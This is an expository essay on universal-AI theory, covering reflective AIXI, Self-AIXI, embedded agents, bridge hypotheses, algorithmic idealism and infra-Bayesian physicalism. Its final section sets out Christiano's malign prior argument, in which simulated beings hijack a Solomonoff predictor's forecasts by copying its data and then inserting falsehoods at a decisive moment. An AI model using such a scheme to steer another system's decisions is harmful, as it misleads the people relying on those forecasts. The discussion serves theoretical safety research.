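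In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match. Any predictable player loses, so the only stable outcome is for both to choose at random with equal odds. Yet a Bayesian agent has no reason to randomize unless it values both actions exactly equally. Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young used this to argue that rational players cannot learn to predict each other in this game. Adding a small random real number to each payoff makes the probability of an exact tie zero.

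Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so arbitrary real-number changes to the payoffs fall outside it. The oracle also determines how to complete the programs that never output anything, which affects the values of the actions and can make the two exactly equal. They prove that Bayesian players with these priors, in a known repeated game, eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's policy is a best reply to the others'. In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up choosing close to 50-50.

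The result extends to players who don't know the game and at first don't know that other players exist. If they explore by Thompson sampling, then in any computable game the probability that each player's policy is within any chosen margin of a best reply approaches 1.

### What reflective oracles cost

A reflective oracle is uncomputable, but Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's probabilities. Wyeth and colleagues extended the proof to larger sets of actions and percepts. The policies in the class are also limit-computable, including the exactly optimal ones. The best known result for exactly optimal AIXI places it one level further from computable. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI, the version of AIXI built on this class, an excellent and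 perhaps underappreciated approach.

The choice of oracle is a new assumption, however. Many oracles satisfy the rules, because the rules don't specify the answers about programs that never output anything. Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle. One could choose an oracle whose answers about such programs encode the digits of Omega, and a learner with that oracle would predict Omega perfectly. The uncomputable worlds the agent can learn therefore depend on the oracle, much as its preferences among computable worlds depend on the reference machine.

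The agents also have to share an oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate agents in the real world. They suggest a shared oracle might be a fair idealization of people from a common culture, or of parts of a single mind. The requirement is less of a problem for an agent that uses the oracle only to model itself and its surroundings. The surroundings needn't consult any oracle, as long as they belong to the class.

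Unlike AIXI, Reflective AIXI can consider hypotheses that contain agents like itself. It still receives percepts and sends actions through fixed channels, and plans as if its own later choices were free inputs to the world. Wyeth and Hutter call its unlimited computation a serious limitation, and its main one, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own intelligence.

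### Self-AIXI

AIXI determines its later actions by planning. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023) replace most of this planning with learning. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has the usual mixture over environments and a second mixture over policies, which it uses to predict its own actions. At each step, it evaluates each available action on the assumption that it will afterwards behave as the policy mixture predicts, and takes the one with the highest value.

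By the agent's own estimate, each choice is at least as good as following the self-model's predictions. The self-model learns from these choices and gradually begins to predict further improvements. Some successful game-playing programs, such as MuZero, similarly train a network to predict the moves that a search would choose. When Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments, Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in two.

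Self-AIXI's self-model lets it predict how damage could affect its own actions. AIXI plans as if it will always make the best choice later, whereas Self-AIXI plans using the actions its self-model predicts, which can depend on what has happened. If its actions have become erratic whenever its processor overheated, it can expect this to happen again and count the resulting bad choices as a reason to avoid overheating. Self-AIXI therefore doesn't have to assume that nothing ever overwrites its policy, at least for kinds of interference it has some experience of.

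Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's under two conditions, one of which is that the class of policies Self-AIXI considers includes its own. They propose adding that policy to the class if it is missing, but this changes the self-model and therefore the policy, so the circularity in the grain of truth problem reappears inside a single agent. Wyeth and colleagues remove this circularity by using a reflective oracle, which yields a class that contains the policy.

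The other condition is that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, its self-model must not undervalue its prospects much more after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. An example shows why the theorem needs this condition. Suppose the agent knows that pressing the left button gives a reward of 0.5 and pressing the right button once gives 0. Pressing right again immediately gives a reward of 1 forever, but pressing left instead returns the agent to the start. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, on a scale where a reward of 1 forever is worth 1. AIXI plans to press right twice, which is worth 0.9.

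Now suppose that Self-AIXI has always pressed left. Its self-model gives 99% to a policy that would return to the left button after a stray right press, and 1% to a policy that would press right again. Pressing right is then worth

0.9 × (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 0.45,

which is less than the 0.5 from pressing left forever. So the agent presses left. If it ever did press right, it would see that a second press was better and make it, so the policy with 1% is the true one. But both policies predict an unbroken run of left presses equally well, and the odds between them never change. The agent stays at 0.5 because it doesn't trust itself to follow through. Here the self-model undervalues the agent's prospects by about 0.5 after a right press and by 0.4 otherwise, and at this discount the theorem doesn't allow such a large ratio.

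Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic cases, but Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown this for any combination of policies and environments. Kim and Lee do without the condition by giving Self-AIXI the same occasional random actions as their own agent, AIQI, and prove a similar guarantee for this version. In the example, one random press of the right button is enough. As with all random exploration, though, these actions can lead the agent into a trap if the world contains one.

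Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Percepts update its mixture over environments and actions update its mixture over policies, so its actions never count as evidence about its surroundings. It still needs unlimited computation to maintain the two mixtures.

### Hypotheses that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, merges the two mixtures. It defines a hypothesis as a *universe*, which gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent updates its weights on both, as joint AIXI does, but Meulemans and colleagues construct the class to include universes that contain such agents. This gives the agent a grain of truth about itself as well as about others.

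They show that reflective oracles can provide this class, and also construct an alternative universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can consult. Kusum has since proved that, for reflective oracles, one can choose the optimal predictor so that its forecasts alone contain enough information to compute every hypothesis in the class.

Merging the mixtures matters when the world contains something similar to the agent. Suppose the shortest description of the agent's policy has 1,000 bits, and another agent in the world runs the same policy. Independent beliefs require a separate description of each agent's policy, or 2,000 bits in total. A single program for the whole universe can describe the policy once and use it twice, which takes perhaps 1,010 bits. Among universes that contain the agent, those with a copy of it get roughly a thousandth of the weight under merged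 beliefs, but only about 2^(−1000) under independent beliefs. The bound on the agent's total prediction loss falls from 2,000 bits to 1,010. Meulemans and colleagues note that these are upper bounds and may be loose. But they prove that, averaged over universes according to the prior, merged beliefs never predict worse than the independent beliefs derived from them.

Two AIs might resemble each other because they share a base model, or because they found the same solution to a similar problem. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always links the agent's policy to its environment to some degree, so the link doesn't require a special assumption.

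### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The link can change what the agent does. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself and has proof that its opponent is a copy. The table gives the agent's reward.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

An agent that treats the copy as a separate part of the environment defects, because defecting earns one point more whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way and also defects, so each gets 1 point.

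An embedded agent conditions on its own action. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and q the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. The agent therefore cooperates if

p − q > ½.

With an exact copy, p is 1 and q is 0, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. If the other player's choice is independent of the agent's, p equals q and the agent defects. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the other player is a copy and a 20% chance that it is a stranger who cooperates half the time, and that the agent's action doesn't affect these chances. Then p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, so cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 1.2. If the chance of a copy is only 40%, the values are 1.4 and 1.6, and the agent defects.

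Causal decision theorists object that the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, so the agent would get one more point by defecting, whatever the copy does. Defenders of the evidential approach can answer that the agent doesn't get the extra point in any universe consistent with its evidence, because the same program determines both choices and the rewards of 3 and 0 never occur. The two sides disagree about whether an agent should evaluate an action by holding the rest of the world fixed, even when it knows that the rest of the world would have been different. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential approach partly because it allows cooperation and partly because present AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent causal interventions.

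The same reasoning led joint AIXI to press a button that did nothing. In the twin case, the agent has proof that a common program underlies the correlation, whereas in the button case the correlation comes only from the prior. Updating on percepts will often expose a false correlation, but it can't test what would have followed from an action the agent never takes.

This becomes more pressing as the agent's self-model converges to its actual policy, because the agent grows nearly certain of what it will do next. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that it will cooperate. Its estimate of what would happen if it defected then depends entirely on the universes in the remaining 0.1%, and it can't test that estimate unless it defects. Meulemans and colleagues require the mixture to give every action a positive probability, so that the estimate is at least defined. They prove that embedded agents with a grain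 of truth come close to an equilibrium in which each plays a best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how the others resemble it. Those beliefs can differ between agents, and convergence to an equilibrium that reflects the true similarities requires further conditions.

The embedded agent resembles AIXI in some respects. If its prior treats policy and environment as independent, it behaves exactly like an agent with separate mixtures for the two. An ordinary agent can also always imitate its best replies by being certain of a single environment, the one defined by the embedded agent's forecasts of percepts given actions. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the imitation hides what the embedded agent is uncertain about, which matters if the agent explores by sampling hypotheses.

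The embedded agent no longer separates beliefs about itself from beliefs about the world, but its actions and percepts still alternate through fixed channels. The version that plans its whole future also still assumes that it will control every later action. Versions that look only a few steps ahead rely on the self-model beyond those steps, as Self-AIXI does. All of these versions need unlimited computation, as Wyeth (2025) acknowledges in the title of a post on embedded agents with reflective oracles, *Unbounded Embedded Agency*.

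### Removing the boundary altogether

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 with what they called space-time embedded intelligence. They proposed several degrees of embedding. In the most extreme, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world.

Such an agent has no protected channels, and its policy is whatever those bits cause the machine to do. Other parts of the computation can read, copy or overwrite the bits. If an anvil destroys the agent's processor, the model represents this as an operation that erases part of the tape. The agent's memory and time are limited to what is available in its world, but calculating which bits would do best across all computable worlds would still take unlimited computation.

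Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but aren't convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is useful for understanding intelligence. AIXI's channels and policy make it possible to state theorems about learning and good choices. If the agent is an arbitrary patch of tape, one first has to define which later patch counts as the same agent and what it would mean for that agent to have chosen differently. Other proposals, such as infra-Bayesian physicalism, rebuild the theory from different foundations.

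In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a property of software. If f₁ is a program, f₂ the interpreter or hardware that runs it, and f₃ the reality where it pursues its goals, then the outcome is f₃(f₂(f₁)). Success therefore depends on the program and the interpreter together, and a claim about the program alone is subjective. Bennett calls the failure to account for this *computational dualism*, by analogy with Descartes. Software corresponds to the mind, hardware to the body, and the interpreter to the pineal gland, where Descartes thought the two interacted. Bennett's main evidence is Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI can be optimal when measured with one reference machine and close to the worst possible when measured with another.

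Using reflective oracles or universes that contain the agent doesn't resolve this objection, because both approaches still measure simplicity with a reference machine that belongs to no particular world. But the objection is weaker for prediction than for action, because the invariance theorem covers only prediction.

Bennett's alternative starts from states of the environment instead of programs. A fact is the set of states in which it holds. A body, or any other system where thinking takes place, determines a finite *vocabulary* of facts. A policy is a statement in this vocabulary that restricts how the system may respond to its inputs. Among policies that give exactly the correct responses in the known cases, Bennett prefers the *weakest*, the one compatible with the most statements in the vocabulary, even if another is shorter. Unlike length, weakness depends on what a policy permits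 and not on how it is written. Bennett argues that if all tasks are equally likely, the weakest policy is the most likely to generalize to new cases. In experiments Bennett cites, weak policies generalized at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of short ones.

This removes the reference machine, but the result still depends on the choice of vocabulary and prior. The vocabulary determines which tasks exist, and therefore what it means for them to be equally likely. Assuming that they are equally likely is itself a prior, which Bennett defends by arguing that any other would have the environment favour some goals over others. To get an upper bound on intelligence that doesn't depend on a particular body, Bennett also chooses the vocabulary that makes learning most useful for the task. Attaining that bound would require searching an infinite space of vocabularies, as Bennett acknowledges, so a physical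 machine could no more attain it than it could implement AIXI.

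## Whether a hypothesis describes a world or only a stream of observations

A hypothesis gains or loses weight only through the observations it prints, even if it simulates a whole universe with the agent inside it. A program that prints the right bits does equally well whether it gets them by simulating stars and brains or by a calculation that contains nothing like a world. Most scientists want a theory to describe what exists as well as predict what they will see. Whether M supports any conclusions about what exists depends on how one interprets its programs.

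### What a theory costs in bits

A program that uses Newton's laws to predict an astronomer's records must contain initial conditions as well as the laws, because the laws determine the planets' later positions from their earlier positions and velocities. It also needs a *pointer*, which specifies where in the modelled world to read off the learner's observations. For a robot with a camera, the pointer must pick out that camera from everything else in the universe and convert the state of its sensor into bits. Each part makes the program longer and so lowers its weight.

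Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that a theory of the whole universe is incomplete until it also locates the observer. Putting the Sun instead of the Earth at the centre of the solar system made astronomers' theory much simpler, but it also made the Earth one of eight planets. Specifying which planet the observer is on takes log₂ 8, or only 3 bits. Specifying one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits.

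In larger worlds, the pointer can add more bits than the simpler laws remove. Writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) gives an endless string, the binary version of Champernowne's number, that contains every finite string. A very short program prints this endless string, and if a finite string can record our whole universe, the record is in it. But this theory, which Hutter calls "a theory of nothing", predicts nothing until we know our position in the string, and specifying the position of a record takes about as many bits as the record itself.

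He makes a similar point about Jürgen Schmidhuber's multiverse, which consists of every computable universe. It contains our universe if ours is computable, but specifying which one is ours is as hard as finding its program. The table gives invented figures for how many bits three theories might need to produce the same million-bit record.

| | One orderly universe | Every computable universe | Champernowne's number |
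|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 2,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Initial conditions | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Pointer | 1,500 | 4,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 4,100 | 1,000,050 |

Random events work the same way. If the laws don't determine the results of 1,000 coin flips, a program can use 1,000 bits to list them. Or it can simulate a separate universe for every combination of results and use 1,000 bits to identify the one the observer is in. Hutter concludes in *Observer localization in multiverse theories* that locating the observer is necessary and sufficient to avoid theories of nothing.

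Pointers also determine what M predicts for a learner that has been copied. Suppose two cameras have recorded the same images so far and are about to record different ones. A commenter in *What does Solomonoff induction say about brain duplication* explains that some hypotheses predict the first camera's images and others the second's, and that the two groups have roughly equal weight unless one camera is easier to specify. A gigantic iron arrow pointing at one camera might make it easier to specify. If the arrow shortens that camera's specification by 3 bits, M gives its next image eight times the probability of the other's, although the arrow has no effect on either camera.

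### Programs that make the same predictions

Suppose one program calculates how the planets move around the Sun and then works out how they look from the Earth. Another calculates the same appearances with the Earth at rest, and the two print the same bits forever. Each observation multiplies the weights of both programs by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes. If the Sun-centred program is 10 bits shorter, the odds in its favour are always 1,024 to 1, even before any data.

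More data can't correct a poor choice of reference machine here. On another machine, the Earth-centred program might be 10 bits shorter, and a learner using that machine would always favour the Earth-centred world by 1,024 to 1.

M can also be written as a mixture in which both programs express the same hypothesis and contribute to a single weight. By Sterkenburg's representation theorem, different machines, fed with different sources of input, can define the same M. The odds of 1,024 to 1 therefore depend on how M is written. Someone who knew all of M's forecasts but not the machine couldn't work out which world was supposed to be more probable.

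Preferring shorter programs sometimes leads to the same conclusions scientists reach about things nobody can observe. Simple laws that produce our galaxy also produce galaxies too far away ever to affect our instruments. A program that deleted those galaxies would print the same observations, but it would need extra instructions to do so. M therefore gives more weight to the program that includes the distant galaxies, which most astronomers also believe exist.

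### Predictors or descriptions

An instrumentalist treats the programs only as predictors. This fits Sterkenburg's presentation of Solomonoff's approach as a theory of universal prediction, and the regret bound requires nothing more. If two programs always make the same forecast, only their combined weight matters.

The drawback is that M then can't be used to answer questions about things outside the data. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy told Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that if an agent models only its own observations, events before it existed are undefined for it. In the usual framework, its goals also can't refer to anything it doesn't observe, whereas a person can care about the suffering of somebody they will never meet. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* criticizes Solomonoff induction for treating the world as "a sort of qualia factory", a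 mechanism for producing experiences.

On Hutter's realist view, the universe exists objectively, and a further process extracts the observer's experience from it. The best account of the world is the shortest program that both generates the universe and extracts that experience. This view gives answers about the distant past and other people, but it assumes that the inner workings of the shortest program resemble reality. No theorem about M establishes this, and the convergence theorem covers only the program's output.

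A realist can reply that scientists make the same assumption whenever they choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well. This is a fair reply, but scientists don't usually claim that their sense of simplicity comes from a particular universal machine. The shortest program may also have no separate part that we could identify as the world. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, an essay on what Solomonoff induction implies about consciousness, notes that the program might merge the physics with the observer's location if that made it shorter.

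### Algorithmic idealism

Markus Müller, the physicist who looked for a natural reference machine, proposes a third interpretation, called *algorithmic idealism*, in which there is fundamentally no external world for the programs to describe. McQueen and Müller (2026) explain and debate this view in *Realism about the external world*. The philosopher Kelvin McQueen believes in an external physical world, and the two wrote the paper together so that neither would misrepresent the other.

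The theory has two postulates. A *self state* is a pattern that contains everything about a person at one moment, including memories and any information the person isn't conscious of. According to the first postulate, you are such a pattern and nothing more. You are not located in any particular brain, although brains may contain copies of the pattern. According to the second, your next self state is random, with the probabilities that a universal method of induction would assign.

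In the simplest version, a self state is a finite string of bits x, and each step adds one bit. The chance that the next bit is b is

P(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)),

which is M's forecast after Solomonoff's rescaling. These numbers are chances, not beliefs, and apply even to patterns that can't think. The theory doesn't require a computer to be running anywhere, since the machine appears only in the definition of the numbers. McQueen and Müller call this version preliminary, because a person whose string only ever grows never forgets anything.

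An external world then emerges in the following sense. Let W be any computable world, possibly with random laws, together with a computable pointer to a growing string of bits inside it, such as the information in somebody's brain. Let μ_W be the probabilities that W gives to that string. Then, with probability at least 2^(−K(μ_W)),

|P(y | x₁…xₙ) − μ_W(y | x₁…xₙ)| → 0 as n grows.

The result follows from treating M as a mixture. Setting lost probability aside, drawing a sequence from M is the same as picking a hypothesis according to its weight and then drawing the sequence from it. The chance of picking μ_W is about 2^(−K(μ_W)). If μ_W is picked, the usual convergence theorem applies, and from then on your experiences unfold almost exactly as if you lived in W. The bound for any particular world is tiny, but the weights of all the hypotheses sum to 1, and simpler worlds are more likely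 to emerge.

This reverses the roles in Solomonoff's convergence theorem, where the world produces the data and M represents a learner's beliefs about it. Here M produces the data, and the world is a summary that becomes accurate in the long run. McQueen and Müller count the appearance of a simple, computable world as a prediction that matches what we see. The match is weak evidence, though, because the computability comes from the choice of M. Defining the chances with programs that could consult a halting oracle would give rise to worlds computable only with that oracle.

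The theory also has to explain why people seem to share a world. If W describes your experience well and contains your friend's brain, you can use it to calculate the chance that you will see your friend watch the sun rise tomorrow. Your friend's own chance of that experience comes from applying P to your friend's self state, and the postulates don't require the two chances to be equal. McQueen and Müller cite a proof that they converge as the friend's self state grows, and that they are close if the self state contains much more information than the shortest program for its behaviour in W. If that information condition fails, you might see your friend carry on as normal while your friend's own chances favour something different. Müller calls such a friend a "probabilistic zombie".

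### Boltzmann brains

Algorithmic idealism is meant to solve puzzles in which a complete physical description doesn't seem to determine what someone should expect. One concerns *Boltzmann brains*, which form by chance out of randomly moving matter, have false memories, and usually fall apart at once. If the universe lasts long enough and keeps fluctuating, it will contain vastly more Boltzmann brains than ordinary observers, and many of those brains will have exactly your memories.

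Adam Elga's principle of indifference gives equal probability to being each of the observers who are in the same state as you. If almost all of those observers are Boltzmann brains, then you are almost certainly one too. But then your memories of learning physics are probably false, which undermines your reason for believing in Boltzmann brains. The physicist Sean Carroll calls this *cognitive instability*, and some cosmologists reject any model that leads to it.

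On Müller's view, asking whether you are an ordinary observer or a Boltzmann brain is like asking whether the number five is the fingers on your left hand or those on your right. You are your self state, and both kinds of brain represent it. You can still ask what you will experience next. Some values of the next hundred bits describe life on Earth continuing, and others describe everything dissolving into hot radiation. McQueen and Müller conclude that the first group has a far higher total probability than the second, however many Boltzmann brains exist.

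They explain this by saying that radiation has nothing to do with your memories, so the shortest way to describe it is to list its bits, which makes each such y very improbable. But there are so many of these strings that their total probability could still be large. The total is small because the corresponding hypotheses have the form "an ordinary world until now, and noise from here on", and they must specify when the noise starts. If your self state contains 10^15 bits, specifying the start usually takes at least about 50 bits, so the total probability is at most about one in 10^15, up to a constant factor that depends on the machine.

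That constant matters more here than McQueen and Müller suggest. They count only claims that hold for every universal machine as predictions of the theory, and they rely on long strings to make the choice of machine unimportant. But for any particular self state, however long, one can design a machine on which noise is the most likely continuation. The theory therefore gives a definite answer about the next minute only if some machines are more natural than others, and Müller's search for a natural machine failed.

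Ebtekar and colleagues reach the same practical conclusion while keeping the external world. They argue that the problem comes from reasoning without a suitable prior, not from any cosmological model, and that it would arise even in a universe without Boltzmann brains. Someone who gives every possible sequence of observations equal probability must expect all the order seen so far to disappear immediately.

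Knowing the laws of physics doesn't help if you give every possible state of the universe equal probability. Your beliefs then describe the *heat death*, the state of maximum disorder, and by the second law of thermodynamics they continue to do so. Observation doesn't help either, because copying the state of the environment into your memory requires memory in a known state, such as all zeros, and clearing memory requires somewhere orderly to dump its old contents. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore also consider an observer who starts with one gigabyte of memory in a known state. This observer can make some measurements, but its beliefs never get more than a gigabyte of entropy away from the heat death. In physical units, that is less than 10^(−13) joules per kelvin, far too little to infer that planets or stars exist.

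Hutter and Müller have been credited with showing that a universal prior avoids the Boltzmann brain problem, even for someone who knows that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains. The length of the pointer, the part of a hypothesis that locates the observer in the world, helps explain why. Suppose your memories contain n bits. In a region of random noise, at most about one location in 2^n holds those memories, so pointers that pick locations without regard to their contents give such brains a total weight of about 2^(−n), however large the region is. A pointer that searches for the right memories must contain a description of them, which saves no bits. A pointer to a brain on an orderly planet might need only a few thousand bits.

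Boltzmann brains therefore don't give much support to idealism over realism combined with a universal prior, since people who hold either view should expect an ordinary day. The two views differ about a fact that neither side can test. Realists who live in a universe full of Boltzmann brains have to accept that most beings who share their memories and reasoning are about to be proved wrong. Müller denies that there is any fact about which of those beings you are.

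### McQueen's objections

McQueen's main objection is that the theory doesn't explain what its chances are chances of. If your self state is about to change, something must make the transition. McQueen considers two candidates from Derek Parfit's work on personal identity.

One is a self that exists in addition to the states, like a soul that jumps from one pattern to the next. But then there would be a definite number of selves, and Müller's answer about Boltzmann brains relied on there being nothing to count. There would also be patterns with no self in them. If a relative's self jumped into a Boltzmann brain while you were talking to them, you would be left talking to nobody. If surgeons put the two halves of somebody's brain in different bodies, the self would go to one of them, and nobody could find out which.

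The other candidate is a self that is only a bundle of closely connected states. In the physical world, continuity in space and time connects them, but Müller's patterns have no location. Similarity between states isn't enough either, because there is a self state in which you read the next sentence and another in which you reread this one, and both have positive probability. If we defined a self as the most probable chain of states, nothing improbable could ever happen to anyone, and the patient with the divided brain would have two equally good continuations.

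Müller replies that the theory doesn't need selves. He takes the question "What happens to me next?" as basic and uses the theory to answer it for any self state. Suppose someone duplicates Alice, then duplicates both copies, and so on for 20 rounds. About a million people then remember being Alice. Müller regards them all as equally real and conscious, and before the experiment P still assigns Alice a probability of becoming each one. Some of them will reject the theory because they have had experiences that were very improbable under P, but Alice was unlikely to become one of those people.

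He compares this to quantum mechanics, where physicists use probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean. Müller concedes that the comparison has a serious weakness. Physicists can repeat an experiment many times and check the frequencies together, but anyone who surveyed the million copies of Alice would find them all, in proportions that needn't match P, and no public record could confirm or refute the chances. McQueen and Müller agree that the interpretation of P needs more work.

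McQueen also challenges the treatment of Boltzmann brains. A self state includes information that the person isn't aware of. In one of Müller's examples, an insect walks towards the edge of a table, and its nervous system contains signs of the edge that the insect hasn't noticed, so P gives it a high chance of falling. By the same reasoning, the outer layers of a Boltzmann brain might already contain signs of the surrounding heat, and then P would give the brain a high chance of disintegrating.

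Müller replies that random fluctuations leave almost no correlation between a brain and its surroundings, so in the vast majority of Boltzmann brains, neither the conscious nor the unconscious part of the self state contains information about what is outside. This answers the counting argument. But Müller accepts that a person has access to only part of their self state, and that the theory doesn't yet include a way to form expectations from that part.

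### Bridge hypotheses

Realists have to connect the world to experience, though they don't have to explain how a world emerges. Rob Bensinger, a critic of AIXI, calls the rules that make this connection *bridge hypotheses*. For example, a physical hypothesis might describe the transistors in a robot, while a bridge hypothesis specifies which of their states count as the robot seeing green.

In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger calls bridge hypotheses, which connect physical hypotheses to perception, "extremely awkward". A designer who permanently separates the two kinds of hypothesis might penalize complexity too much in one and too little in the other. Bridging rules that work for one kind of brain might also fail when someone extends the visual cortex onto new hardware, producing new kinds of experience. One commenter replied that nobody should try to get rid of bridges,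 because a physical layer is a powerful idea and something has to connect it to perception.

*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* divides a hypothesis into physics, a bridge that gives the experiences at any location, and the observer's own location. It then presents an argument by a writer known as cube_flipper against *computationalism*, the view that a brain's experiences depend only on the computations it carries out. A rival view identifies experience with a physical phenomenon, such as a pattern in the brain's electromagnetic field. The rival's bridge only needs to pick out that pattern, while a computationalist bridge must identify a computation through many layers, from electrical components to logic gates to machine code to programs. The computationalist bridge is therefore longer, so if both views fit the data, Solomonoff induction gives the rival more weight.

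The essay's author sympathizes with computationalism and suspects that a short general rule determines when a physical system carries out a computation. Such a rule would remove most of the extra length. But nobody has found an accepted rule, and if the right one is uncomputable, no program can contain it.

Using M here also raises a more basic problem. If both bridges give the same bits for the learner's own observations, a 20-bit difference in length fixes the odds between them at about a million to one, and no discovery can change those odds. The bridges disagree mostly about other people's experiences, which never appear in the learner's data. To reach a conclusion about consciousness, the argument has to assume that the bridge in the shortest program is the true theory of experience. A realist may accept this assumption, but an instrumentalist has no reason to.

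### Searching the world for one's own program

Kosoy thinks bridge rules distort learning as well as lengthen hypotheses. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that physics continues as before, and another is that a constant of nature changes whenever all the pixels are black. No physicist would take the second seriously, because cameras have no special place in the laws of nature. But the robot's programs describe what the camera sees, and "all pixels black" is very simple to specify in those terms, so the exception adds only a few bits to a program's length.

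Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesian physicalism* to remove this privileged point of view. Its hypotheses describe the universe from outside, with no pointer to the agent. The agent knows its own source code and searches each hypothetical universe for places where that code is running. A hypothesis fits the agent's observations if the code is running somewhere in that universe on the inputs the agent has received. An exception for black pixels would then have to describe that particular camera in terms of particles and fields, which would take a great many bits.

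The theory therefore needs a test for whether a universe runs a given program. Each hypothesis describes the physical world, the outputs of programs, and how they are connected. For a program that outputs 0 or 1, the test compares what the physical world would be like with each output. If the two are completely different, as when a computer shows the output on its screen, the universe runs the program. If they are the same, there is no reason to think it does. Kosoy calls the operation that extracts this information the *bridge transform*.

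For example, suppose an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers its own program with a red room as the input, and supposes first that the output is "raise the left hand", then "raise the right hand". If the physical world described by the hypothesis would differ between the two cases, the agent is seeing a red room somewhere in that world.

Observations still matter in this theory because they are the inputs to the agent's code. But the description of the agent is the same for every hypothesis, so it no longer affects the odds between them. The bridge transform also offers the kind of general rule that defenders of computationalism need for deciding when a system is running a computation.

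The theory is called "infra-Bayesian" because a hypothesis may be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the policy with the best result in the worst case. This lets the agent learn about part of the world while leaving the rest open. Combined with the bridge transform, however, it means the agent can never be sure that a program isn't running, because a more detailed description of the universe could always reveal further running programs. If the agent wanted some program not to run, the worst case would always be that the program runs, whatever the agent did. The theory therefore allows only goals for which more running programs are never worse, so an agent can't object even to a computation that amounts to a person suffering. Kosoy describes this restriction, the *monotonicity principle*, as the most controversial part of the theory and says that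 nobody understands it well.

The agent also can't care about physical things directly. It can value paperclips only by valuing computations that contain them, so a simulated paperclip is worth as much as a steel one. The number of copies of a computation doesn't matter either, so ten identical observers count the same as one, whereas the principle of indifference would give them ten times the probability. Kosoy defends ignoring the number of copies by asking what counts as two copies of a running program. Two servers in different rooms may seem to run two copies, but it is much less clear whether one machine does if it calculates every byte twice to catch errors, or if it has thicker wires.

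Some of the mathematics is unfinished. Kosoy and Appel didn't explicitly define a simplicity prior for their hypotheses. Kosoy expects one similar to Solomonoff's to work, which would again require choosing a reference machine. They also proved no bounds on how much the agent loses while it learns. Kosoy expects simple bounds when the agent can find out by experiment which universe it is in, with almost no loss. Even these bounds need a rule for memory, because the agent might otherwise consider it possible that somebody had just started running its code with false memories. Under this rule, the agent treats its behaviour as its own choice only if the universe has also run the agent's code on the earlier parts of the agent's history.

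AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no finite source code and can't use the theory to find itself. Kosoy suggests that an agent with access to a powerful enough computer might discover a physicalist hypothesis without its designers building one in. An agent that keeps its pointers would still compare worlds partly by how easy its observations are to find in them, so it could favour a world whose inhabitants had deliberately put those observations somewhere easy to describe.

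## Whether simulation hypotheses dominate the prior

In 2016 Paul Christiano made the *malign prior argument*, which is that the inhabitants of a simulated world could exploit the higher weight M gives to worlds where the learner's observations are easy to find. Suppose the people of a very simple universe worked out what a learner in another universe had observed and wrote it down somewhere easy to find. The shortest program that prints the learner's data might then be one that simulates those people, and M's next forecast would be whatever they chose to write next.

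### Christiano's argument

The shortest program that outputs a camera's data could do so by simulating another universe. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) illustrates this with an invented version of the programming language Python, in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except in text between quotation marks. Python has a command that runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to do almost anything in the new language is to write that command, typing each letter ten times, and put an ordinary Python program in quotation marks after it. If the new language had security features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them.

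A program that predicts what somebody will type next could simulate the person's room, the Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. M weights programs by length, regardless of running time, so the last program may have the most weight if simpler laws in the other universe make it the shortest.

The argument has five premises:

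1. Some computable universe with a very short program evolves intelligent life.
2. Some of its inhabitants want to influence decisions that others make using M.
3. They can find out what data such a learner has seen, and reproduce them.
4. Specifying the data through their output takes fewer bits in total than specifying the same data through the learner's real sensors.
5. They reproduce the data correctly until a decision that matters to them, and then write something false.

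If all five conditions hold, M's forecast at that decision is mostly what these beings chose. Before that decision, both programs print the same bits, so no observation changes the odds between them.

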